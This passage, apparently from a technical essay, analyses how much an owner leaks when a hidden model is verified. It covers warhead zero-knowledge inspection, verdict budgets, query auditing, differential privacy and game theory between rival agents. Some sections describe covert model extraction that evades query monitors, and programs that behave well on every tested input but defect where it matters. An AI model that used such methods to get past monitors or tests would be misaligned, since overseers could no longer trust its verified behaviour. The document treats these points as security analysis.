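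Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe the warhead version in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. A beam of neutrons passes through the object onto an array of 367 detectors. Neutrons can form bubbles in the detectors they reach, and dense parts of the object block more neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally form an image of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with bubbles. Where it expects a genuine warhead to add 300 bubbles, for example, it preloads 700, so that every detector should end up with about 1,000. The inspector could have written down that result, including its random scatter, without measuring anything. Zero-knowledge proofs use a simulator to make the same argument.

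The host could cheat by preparing preloads that match a fake. To deter this, the inspectors bring in a reference warhead, for example one taken from a deployed missile, and decide at the last moment which detectors to use on which object. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) calculated the odds for one reference warhead and nine fakes. There is a one in ten chance that the inspectors pair every object with its matching preload. If the test also misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host has a 19% chance of escaping detection, which repeated tests would reduce.

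Philippe and colleagues then tried the method on blocks of steel and aluminium, using seven detectors. With an object identical to the reference, the counts were consistent with pure noise. The team clearly detected three of four altered arrangements. The fourth, in which aluminium replaced one steel cube, gave a deviation that noise would produce about 1.3% of the time. An inspector who rejected only results that noise would produce less than 1% of the time would have accepted this arrangement.

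#### What an inspector learns from a mismatch

When the object isn't genuine, the counts no longer cancel out. If a fake adds 450 bubbles where a real warhead would add 300, the detector ends at about 1,150. The inspector learns the difference between the two objects at each position. An inspector who later finds out how the fake was built can calculate the 450 and subtract the difference to get the 300, which is part of the secret image.

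*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, describes the extreme case in which the neutron source never runs and the detectors show the preload itself. If every preload from 0 to 1,000 were equally likely, each detector would reveal about 3.7 bits about the warhead, and 367 detectors would reveal up to about 1,300 bits. The total would be lower in practice because neighbouring detectors show similar values. A box that displayed only a green or red light would reveal one bit, but both sides would have to trust it.

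Philippe and colleagues consider this leakage a useful deterrent, since a host that cheats endangers its own secrets. But an honest host can also make mistakes, and Marleau and colleagues warn that a slight misalignment can gradually leak the design even if the object passes every time. If the misalignment adds five bubbles to one detector in every measurement, random scatter of about 32 bubbles hides the bias at first. After 160 measurements, the scatter in the average falls to about 2.5 bubbles, and the bias begins to show.

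Glaser and colleagues and Marleau and colleagues both suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. Like a joint verdict, this lets the inspector see that some counts are wrong but not where. There are 367! ways to order the 367 detectors, so shuffling can hide at most about 2,600 bits. Marleau and colleagues caution that the spread of the counts might still reveal something.

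A series of matches shows only that the objects are alike. They could all be empty containers, so at least one must have been authenticated in some other way. The same applies to a bank that proves every month that it still uses the model it committed to last year. Those proofs reveal nothing new about the weights if the bank is honest, but they reassure a regulator only if last year's model passed a proper audit.

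### Charging for surprises

When checks are expected to pass, a simple way to limit what they reveal is to stop at the first fail, the strictest version of the SparseValidate rule described earlier. With this limit, a series of 1,000 checks reveals at most ten bits, and a series of a million reveals at most twenty.

Ten bits may still be too many, because a rival can design the checks so that a single fail reveals something precise. It might ask whether accuracy is at least 80%, then 80.1%, and so on until the model fails, which gives the accuracy to within a tenth of a point. The sparse vector technique, which Dwork and others introduced in 2009, adds noise to prevent such precise conclusions. Only the surprising answers use much of the privacy budget.

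Suppose that each check counts the model's mistakes on some selection from a fixed pool of test items, and the model fails if the count exceeds a limit. As in the distance-based scheme above, the owner wants to hide the difference between models that disagree on one item. It proceeds as follows:

1. It adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the limit, once, and keeps the result secret.
2. For each check, it adds fresh noise of scale 4/ε to the count of mistakes.
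3. It answers "pass" as long as the noisy count stays below the noisy limit.
4. At the first fail it stops, or draws new noise for the limit and pays for another round.

The whole round has a privacy loss of at most ε, however many passes it contains. If two models differ on one item, every count differs by at most one between them, so raising the noisy limit by one preserves the entire run of passes. That single shift changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Preserving the fail requires a separate shift, which accounts for the other ε/2.

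With ε = 1 and 1,000 checks, the standard error formula gives a 95% chance that every verdict is right if each count is at least 85 mistakes away from its limit. A model that makes about 50 mistakes on a 1,000-item test with a limit of 150 would therefore pass reliably. For a million checks, the necessary margin rises only to about 140. If the owner instead added separate noise to each of 1,000 counts and kept the total ε at 1 by basic composition, the noise would have a scale of 1,000 mistakes, equal to the number of items in the test.

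The technique works well for routine monitoring of a model that is comfortably within its limits, but poorly for one that barely meets them, because the noise would then decide many of the verdicts. The owner also must not publish the noisy count that caused a fail, because the calculation does not account for what that count would reveal about the secret limit. Like the distance-based scheme, the technique offers little protection against a rival that wants only an approximate copy.

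### Refusing to answer

An owner can track how much the verifier could have inferred and stop at a limit, instead of counting verdicts. Ajarra and Basu describe an audit that narrows 1,000 candidate models to 20, which leaks 5.64 bits. Under a five-bit limit, the owner would have to stop while at least 32 candidates remained.

The lender can't enforce such a limit just by refusing any question whose true answer would break it, because a refusal can reveal the answer. Suppose the rival must always be left with at least 64 possible values for the first weight, which is 120, and the lender has already confirmed that the weight is below 128. The rival now asks whether it is below 120. The true answer is no, which would leave only the eight values from 120 to 127, so the lender refuses. If the answer were yes, 120 values would remain and the lender would have given it. The rival can therefore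 infer from the refusal that the weight is between 120 and 127.

Databases have the same problem. Shmatikov's lecture *Query Auditing* distinguishes offline auditing, which checks whether past answers revealed anything forbidden, from online auditing, which decides whether to answer each new question as it arrives. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed in 2005 that an offline method can't simply be used online, because refusing to answer can itself reveal information. Their solution, simulatable auditing, bases each decision on the questions and the answers already given, without using the secret data.

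Under such a rule, the lender refuses a question if any answer that is still possible would break the limit. It would refuse the question about 120 whatever the weight was, and the rival could have predicted this. With 128 values left, the lender would answer only a question that splits them exactly in half. After that, it would answer no more questions about this weight. Even a lucky rival would learn at most two bits in total.

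In 2011, Mardziel and others applied the same principle to an owner that tracks probabilities. The owner starts with an estimate of what the rival believes, updates it after each answer, and refuses any question that could make some guess too likely to be right.

If a simulatable rule is public, the verifier can also check that a refusal follows from it, so the owner can't use refusals to conceal a failing model. But the rule makes the owner refuse many harmless questions. For example, the question about 120 would have been safe for 120 of the 128 remaining weights.

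Tracking can also go wrong if the owner underestimates what the rival knew at the start. For a neural network, the owner usually can't compute the candidate set, so it has to count answers instead. It may also count possible weights when it should count possible behaviours. The lender makes the same decisions for every first weight from 90 to 134, so a rival that knows the other weights could still learn the lender's entire behaviour under a limit that leaves 45 possible values for the first.

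Learning theory gives some guidance on how many answers are too many. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing AI models while the owner authorises each use, states that an owner can resist extraction only if it gives fewer than

c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers about random inputs. Here d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error the thief would tolerate (not the privacy parameter), δ is the thief's chance of failure and c is a constant. With d = 11, an error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 1,400 × c. The theorem doesn't specify c, and it says only that exceeding the limit is unsafe. A rival that chooses its inputs well may need far fewer answers.

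### Budgets that miss some of the questions

A limit protects the owner only if it covers everything the rival learns. If ten regulators each receive four different verdicts and share them, they have up to 40 bits between them. The owner can set one total for all verifiers, but then a hostile verifier can use it up and block everybody else's audit. Where practical, it is better for the owner to answer one agreed list of checks and send everyone the same results, so that verifiers gain nothing by sharing.

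Arms control may soon face this problem too. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype that tracks warheads with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. It also describes a planned extension in which any agreed number of a treaty's signatories could take part in enforcement. A country in such a system would have to assume that the others share what they learn.

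Limits on individual accounts are even weaker, because one rival can open many accounts. Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February 2026, and a limit of 40 verdicts per account would have allowed them 960,000 verdicts in total. An owner that can't tell who holds each account has to apply one shared budget to all of them, as with contest leaderboards.

A limit on the number of verdicts per version can fail when successive versions share weights. Suppose the lender allows 16 verdicts on each version and changes only the fifth weight every year. The rival asks for the binary digits of the first two weights in the first year, the third and fourth in the second year, and the fifth in the third year. It then has the complete current model from 40 verdicts, although the lender never gave more than 16 on any version.

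The lender was wrong to restore the whole budget after each update. An update should restore it only to the extent that earlier answers no longer describe the current model. After the first year, the rival knew two weights, and the update changed neither of them, so the lender should have allowed no further questions. The same applies to an owner that fine-tunes a large model and leaves most of its weights nearly unchanged.

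Adding fresh noise to the answers for each version of the model lets a rival average out the noise across versions, since most verdicts will not have changed. Reusing the coin flip that set the earlier noise prevents this, but any change in the reply then proves that the true verdict has changed.

### Monitors that look for extraction

Many owners try to detect model extraction from their customers' queries. A monitor might flag a customer whose inputs look unlike ordinary data or cluster near the model's decision boundary. It should stop anyone who is extracting the model and leave honest customers alone.

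Karchmer proved in 2023 that no efficient monitor can do both by examining the distribution of queries for the class of models that can be written as polynomial-size decision trees. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, that a computer can't quickly recover a hidden string from many equations about its digits when some of the equations are wrong.

The proof builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which studies how a scientist could have an untrusted laboratory run experiments without the laboratory learning what the scientist discovers. A rival can use a similar method on a model's owner, sending questions that look like an honest customer's and using secret information to learn more from the answers than an observer could. The questions don't depend on earlier answers, so the rival can write them all in advance. An owner that vets a long list of individual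 cases therefore can't count on spotting the attack.

The theorem means that an owner shouldn't treat a lack of alarms as evidence that nobody is extracting its model. Monitors can still be useful, because real thieves are often careless, and Anthropic's early evidence, described above, was that new defences had sharply reduced the data that distillers collected. A cap on the number of answers could also still work, because even a covert rival has to ask enough questions to learn the model.

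A provider can slow a rival's queries without identifying the rival or judging customers' intentions. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a system in which a customer's computer must solve a puzzle before it receives an answer, and the puzzle is harder if the query reveals more, according to a measure taken from differential privacy. A rival with enough computing power can still solve the puzzles.

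An owner can also look for copies afterwards. Shen and colleagues add noise to a network's embeddings, which lets the owner test whether a suspicious model resembles the original too closely. The bound on the test's error shrinks exponentially as the owner checks more inputs. For missed copies, however, the bound covers only sampling error and assumes that a copy's true similarity score is above the chosen threshold. The owner also needs the suspicious model's embeddings. A company that sells a stolen model may eventually have to provide them, but a rival that privately uses its copy to predict the owner's decisions does not have to.

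## Mutual verification between rival agents

When two rivals check each other's models, each is both an owner and a verifier. Either can gain an advantage from a few facts about what the other side wants or how it would respond to a threat, and these facts take far fewer bits than the model's full weights.

### What a rival can use before it has a copy

Suppose the owner is selling something and would accept any price above 40, while the rival would pay up to 90. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near the middle, at 65. If the rival knows the owner's limit, called the reservation point, and can make a final offer, it will offer 41. The rival needs at most seven yes-or-no verdicts to find a limit between 0 and 100 to the nearest whole number, so revealing seven bits of information lowers the owner's price from 65 to 41.

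A rival can need even fewer verdicts to learn when the owner would retaliate. If the rival can rank ten provocations by severity, and knows that the owner retaliates against everything beyond some point on the list, four verdicts are enough to find that point. This rival wants to predict the owner's choices in the situations that matter, which is the loosest of the aims described at the start.

### Learning what an agent wants

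A rival may want to know all of the owner's preferences, for example because the two are considering a merger of the kind Dai described. Suppose the owner values a deal by adding up 20 features, each multiplied by a weight. The weights are in money, from 0 to 100 per unit of the feature. The rival asks questions of the form "would you prefer deal A to deal B with a payment of x added?" If d_1 to d_20 are the differences between the two deals in each feature, the answer is yes when

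w_1 × d_1 + w_2 × d_2 + ... + w_20 × d_20 > x

The possible weights start as a 20-dimensional cube, and each answer rules out everything on one side of a flat cut through what remains. To know every weight to within 1 instead of 100, the rival has to shrink the volume by a factor of 100^20, or about 2^133. It therefore needs at least 133 answers if it considers all the weights in the cube equally likely and wants to be sure of succeeding.

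A rival that chooses the deals can nearly reach this minimum. It asks about one feature at a time and finds each weight by bisection, which takes seven questions per weight and 140 in all.

Suppose instead that the owner, or the course of the negotiation, determines which deals come up, and the rival chooses only the payment x. The rival can still choose x so that the cut passes through the centre of mass of the remaining weights. Grunbaum proved in *Partitions of Mass-Distributions and of Convex Bodies by Hyperplanes* (1960) that such a cut through a convex body in n dimensions leaves at most 1 − (n/(n + 1))^n of the volume on either side. With 20 features this is 62.3%, so 195 answers shrink the volume by a factor of 100^20. The limit stays below 63.3% for any number of features, which gives the round figure of 200 answers.

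But the volume can be tiny while the rival still doesn't know some of the weights. If all the deals differ only in the first feature, 133 halvings shrink the volume by a factor of more than 100^20 but leave the other 19 weights completely unknown, because the remaining set is thin in only one direction. The rival also can't learn the overall scale of the weights if the deals never include money, however small the volume becomes, because doubling all the weights would change no answer.

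In *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making*, Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016) studied this problem for a guesser who has no control over the deals and wants to predict the value of each one. They proved that always cutting through the centre can make the number of bad guesses grow with the square of the number of features. Their method stops counting volume in directions where the remaining set is already narrow, and the number of bad guesses then grows only slightly faster than the number of features. With 20 features and an error of 0.01 (on a scale where the whole list of weights has length at most 1), the formulas give about 1,800 bad guesses for the first method and 220 for the second, ignoring constant factors.

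One application is a seller who sets a price for each product and sees only whether the buyer accepts. A rival can therefore learn preferences from ordinary offers and refusals. Verification makes this easier because the owner has to answer truthfully. In ordinary bargaining, the owner could refuse a good offer to mislead the rival, and a single misleading answer would make the rival discard the true weights.

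The example assumes that the rival knows the 20 features, that the weights stay fixed, and that no feature changes the value of another. If every pair of features also had its own weight, there would be 210 weights, and the minimum would rise to about 1,400 answers. A neural network may not represent its preferences as a simple list of weights. Still, 133 bits is about a hundred-billionth of the information in a trillion 16-bit parameters, so even if the estimate is wrong by a large factor, preferences would be much easier to learn than the model.

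### Reading the other side's program

Game theorists have studied agents that can inspect each other, and their earliest result makes openness look attractive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect.

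In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. Both can submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. Neither player then gains by switching programs, because the other's program would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1 instead of 3. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could limit it to.

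This seems to recommend revealing everything because the model contains no reason for secrecy. Both players know all the payoffs, they play once, and their programs contain no private information. The program above also reveals nothing new to a partner that cooperates with it, since the partner already has the same text.

Requiring identical texts is also impractical, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call these equilibria very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that simulate each other, so that two programs that act the same get the same treatment. Other programs look for a proof instead. DupocBot, for example, cooperates only if it can prove, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the limit is high enough.

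DupocBot checks only whether it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, which is close to a property query. If a verifier publishes its rule for cooperating, the owner of a hidden program could in principle prove with one verdict that the program will cooperate with that rule. The owner would also have to show that the program it committed to is the one that will act.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that each receive only partial information about the other. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the possible pure-strategy outcomes are the same as if neither could see anything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Tests on sample inputs allow such hidden changes, because an owner can write a program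 that behaves well on every tested input and defects on the one that matters.

An owner can therefore leak a lot about its model without earning any cooperation, if its answers concern the wrong behaviour. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, but they leave open whether this holds in general. A verifier benefits from questions that make it hard to cheat undetected, and the number of bits leaked doesn't measure that difficulty.

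### Disclosing only to someone who discloses back

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) add the private information that Tennenholtz left out. In their example, two countries are close to war over territory. Country 1 proposes a way to divide it, and they fight if country 2 rejects the offer. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who came to assess the army would discover which.

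If country 1 thinks country 2 is unlikely enough to have a strong army, it goes to war even when country 2 is strong. Country 2's secret is only two bits, whether its army is strong and where its weak point is. Admitting the inspectors could prevent the war by revealing the army's strength, but country 2 won't admit them because country 1 would also learn the weak point and could attack it.

An attacker doesn't need even the full second bit. Suppose country 1 gains 10 from a correctly aimed attack and loses 15 from a wrongly aimed one. At even odds, attacking would lose it 2.5 on average, so it doesn't attack. It breaks even when it is 60% sure of the location. A hint that is right 60% of the time leaks only about 0.03 bits, and a slightly more accurate hint makes the attack worthwhile.

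DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a device that discloses a player's information only to players whose devices would disclose theirs and carry out an agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the others share their information with each other but not with that player, whom they punish. Country 2 could then admit inspectors from country 1 if country 1 had bound itself not to attack the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every efficient outcome that leaves each player at least as well off, on average, as it would be under punishment.

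The owner can therefore reveal everything if the other side first gives up the ability to exploit the information. This is hard to arrange between rivals. The commitment has to cover every later use of the information, including in dealings that nobody has thought of yet, and the owner can't take the information back if the commitment fails. The rival also has to let the owner inspect its commitment, which reveals something about the rival.

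DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that sharing source code may expose private information before the other side has disclosed anything. They suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from the code that holds its secrets. Alternatively, copies of the two agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box, which would erase its contents if a copy tried to send out information that the other agent's device had refused to disclose. The copies' permitted reports would still leak information, just as verdicts do.

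They also give a version for programs that simulate each other. To avoid simulating forever, the programs sometimes cooperate unconditionally, which a cheat can exploit. If each program does this with a 1% chance at each step, the formula limits the cheat's gain to about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

Country 2 may not need any of this if it can prove that its army is strong without revealing anything else. A zero-knowledge proof can reveal a useful fact and hide a dangerous one, as long as they are different facts. It can't do this for a reservation point, because the fact that would show whether a deal is possible is also the one the rival could exploit.

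### How using a secret gives it away

An owner that answers no questions still reveals information by acting. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns worked out the theory of this between 1965 and 1968 while researching arms control negotiations, and Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* collects that research. In their basic model, two players with opposite interests play the same game many times, but only one knows which of several possible games it is.

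Renault (2018), in a survey also called *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, describes a simple case with two equally likely games, A and B. In both, the informed player picks top or bottom while the other picks left or right. The informed player earns 1 at top-left in game A or at bottom-right in game B, and nothing otherwise.

If the informed player picks top in game A and bottom in game B, it earns 1/2 on average in the first round. But this reveals which game it is, so the other player can hold the informed player to zero from then on. If the informed player ignores its secret and picks at random, it earns 1/4 in every round. Using the secret immediately is therefore worse when play lasts more than two rounds, although the informed player can safely use it in the last round.

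In other games, the informed player does best by revealing part of its secret. Here is Renault's example, with the payoff in game A before the payoff in game B:

| Informed player's choice | Other picks left | Other picks middle | Other picks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 or 0 | 0 or 4 | 2 or −2 |
| Bottom | 4 or 0 | 0 or 4 | −2 or 2 |

If the other player knows which game is being played, it picks middle in A and left in B, and the informed player earns nothing. If the other player doesn't know, it picks right, and the informed player again averages zero. The informed player does better to choose a row once and keep to it, picking top with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B. If the other player sees top, it believes game A has probability 3/4, and it loses at least 1 per round on average whichever of its three choices it makes. The informed player therefore gains 1 per round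 by revealing 0.19 bits about which game is being played.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all such games. Let u(p) be the most that the informed player can secure per round when the other player believes p and learns nothing further. By revealing part of its secret, the informed player can split the belief p into several beliefs that average to p. In a long game, the most it can secure per round is the highest average of u over such splits. In the example above, u is 0 at even odds and 1 at odds of three to one either way, so splitting even odds into those two beliefs secures 1 per round.

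In a shorter game the secret can be worth more per round, but the extra value is limited to an amount that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. In the first example, the informed player can secure at most 0.35 per round over 100 rounds, compared with 0.25 in the long run. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extended part of the theorem to other ways of scoring an infinite game. The informed player can still secure the best average over splits, but the uninformed player can't always prevent it from getting more.

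This theory recommends revealing information only when the immediate benefit outweighs the future advantage lost. But in it the players' interests are directly opposed, so neither gains from being trusted, and the informed player decides what its actions reveal. An owner that gives exact, proved answers can't choose to reveal only 0.19 bits of a secret. It would have to add noise, such as randomised response with a 3/4 chance of a true answer.

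When the two sides' interests partly coincide, the informed player can announce something about its secret, and both can then follow an agreed plan backed by threats of punishment. Renault explains that the informed player must be indifferent between the announcements it might make, or it would always choose the better one. A proof would remove this condition, since the owner couldn't make a false announcement. *Bayesian repeated games and reputation* gives conditions under which players who each know only their own payoffs can achieve every equilibrium payoff by revealing everything. The result holds only for infinitely patient players and fails when they discount the future, so an owner whose talks may end soon can't rely on it.

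### Sharing the exposure

If two rivals have to reveal something to each other, they can limit the imbalance by taking turns. With 100 verdicts each and strict alternation, one side can quit having received at most one more verdict than it gave, compared with 100 more if the other side gives all its verdicts first. Alternation limits only the difference in number, and the last verdict may still matter more than all the others.

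Taking turns revealing evidence isn't always better. *Achieving Cooperation under Privacy Concerns* (Dziuda and Gradwohl, 2012) models two players who each hold evidence they can reveal in pieces. A joint project succeeds only if both have sound evidence and reveal all of it. A sham player's evidence is flawed, but the other player discovers this only after seeing enough of it.

A simplified version shows when alternation helps. Suppose each side has two pieces of evidence, and a genuine player loses 10 by revealing both to a sham. The first piece accounts for 2 of this loss, and having to show it exposes a sham 80% of the time. If player 1 reveals everything first, it loses 10 when player 2 is a sham, but player 2 loses nothing when player 1 is a sham. If they alternate, player 1 loses 3.6 on average against a sham and player 2 loses 0.4. The combined loss falls from 10 to 4.

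Suppose instead that the first piece accounts for half of the loss from full disclosure and exposes a sham only 20% of the time. The combined loss from alternation is then 13, so it is better for one side to go first. In this example, alternation is better exactly when the first piece's share of the loss is smaller than its chance of exposing a sham. Dziuda and Gradwohl likewise advise players to begin with evidence that does little harm to reveal or is likely to show whether they are genuine.

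In *To reveal or not to reveal*, Augenblick and Bodoh-Creed (2018) reach a related conclusion for two parties, such as firms considering a merger, that want to know whether they match. The best order for revealing traits depends on how sensitive each trait is, but not on how rare it is. Revealing a rare trait gives away more at once, but it also ends the talks with more of the mismatched partners before they learn anything else.

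The two sides could also agree on equal budgets, but this can favour one of them heavily. The following table applies the earlier arithmetic, with weights from 0 to 100 and a budget of 35 verdicts:

| Agent answering the questions | Bits needed to find its weights to within 1 | Most that 35 verdicts can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features | 33 | everything |
| 20 features | 133 | 26% |
| 20 features, each weight already known to within 10 | 66 | 53% |

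The simpler agent reveals all its preferences and learns at most about a quarter of the other's. The last row shows that prior knowledge, perhaps from an earlier version of the agent, has a similar effect. How much a side learns also depends on how well it chooses its questions. If two agents with 20 features each give 140 verdicts, a side that bisects every weight learns all of the other's weights, while a side that could predict 95% of the answers learns only about 40 bits.

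They could instead set budgets in proportion to what each has to hide. The agent with five features would then answer nine questions while the other answers 35. But to agree on this, each has to say how complex it is and how much it already knows about the other, and each has an incentive to claim to be the more exposed side. Revealing the same number of bits also wouldn't mean suffering the same harm, as the weak point shows.

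It is more sensible for each side to stop when the harm from revealing more about itself would outweigh the benefit of added trust. Suppose an agent thinks its counterpart is honest with probability 80%. The agent gains 10 from a deal with an honest counterpart and loses 40 from a deal with a cheat, so without checks a deal is worth nothing on average. Each check catches a cheat half the time, so the first check is worth 4, the second 2, and the next three 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the agent has to answer one question in return for each check, and each answer reveals information that reduces its payoff by 0.4, it should stop after four checks.

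In practice, exposure rarely grows so evenly. A few hints about the weak point do country 2 no harm until country 1 becomes confident enough to attack, so an agent has to consider what the whole series of answers could reveal before it gives the first one. It should also agree in advance on when to stop, because stopping just before a sensitive question can reveal the answer, as with the refusals described above.

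### When exposure helps the owner

Revealing some of a hidden model can benefit its owner. Suppose two agents are dividing two goods, which one values at 10 and 2 and the other at 2 and 10. If they know nothing about each other and split each good in half, both get 6. If they reveal which good they prefer, both can get 10. Similarly, a threat of retaliation deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, and programs that cooperate conditionally depend on the other side seeing the condition.

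Secrecy may protect an owner less than it expects, and the owner may gain from disclosure even when some of its news is bad. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a classic result, called unravelling, for players who can prove what they know. Players with the best news disclose it, so others interpret silence as a sign of worse news. Those with the next best news then disclose too, and this continues until nearly everybody has disclosed.

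The owner can enlarge the gains from a deal by showing which goods it prefers, but showing the worst deal it would accept lets the rival take those gains. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses a sender facing a receiver who, with full knowledge, would leave the sender with no more than its minimum. In some equilibria, the sender ends up worse off than if it had no evidence to disclose, but in others it does about as well as if it could commit in advance to the best disclosure policy.

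Proofs about retaliation can also help or hurt an owner. Suppose an owner would retaliate against the sixth of ten ranked provocations but not the fifth. It gains by proving that it would respond to the sixth, but loses if its rival learns that it would not respond to the fifth. It could offer only the first proof, but a rival that expects owners to prove every threat they would carry out may conclude from the missing proof that the fifth provocation is safe.
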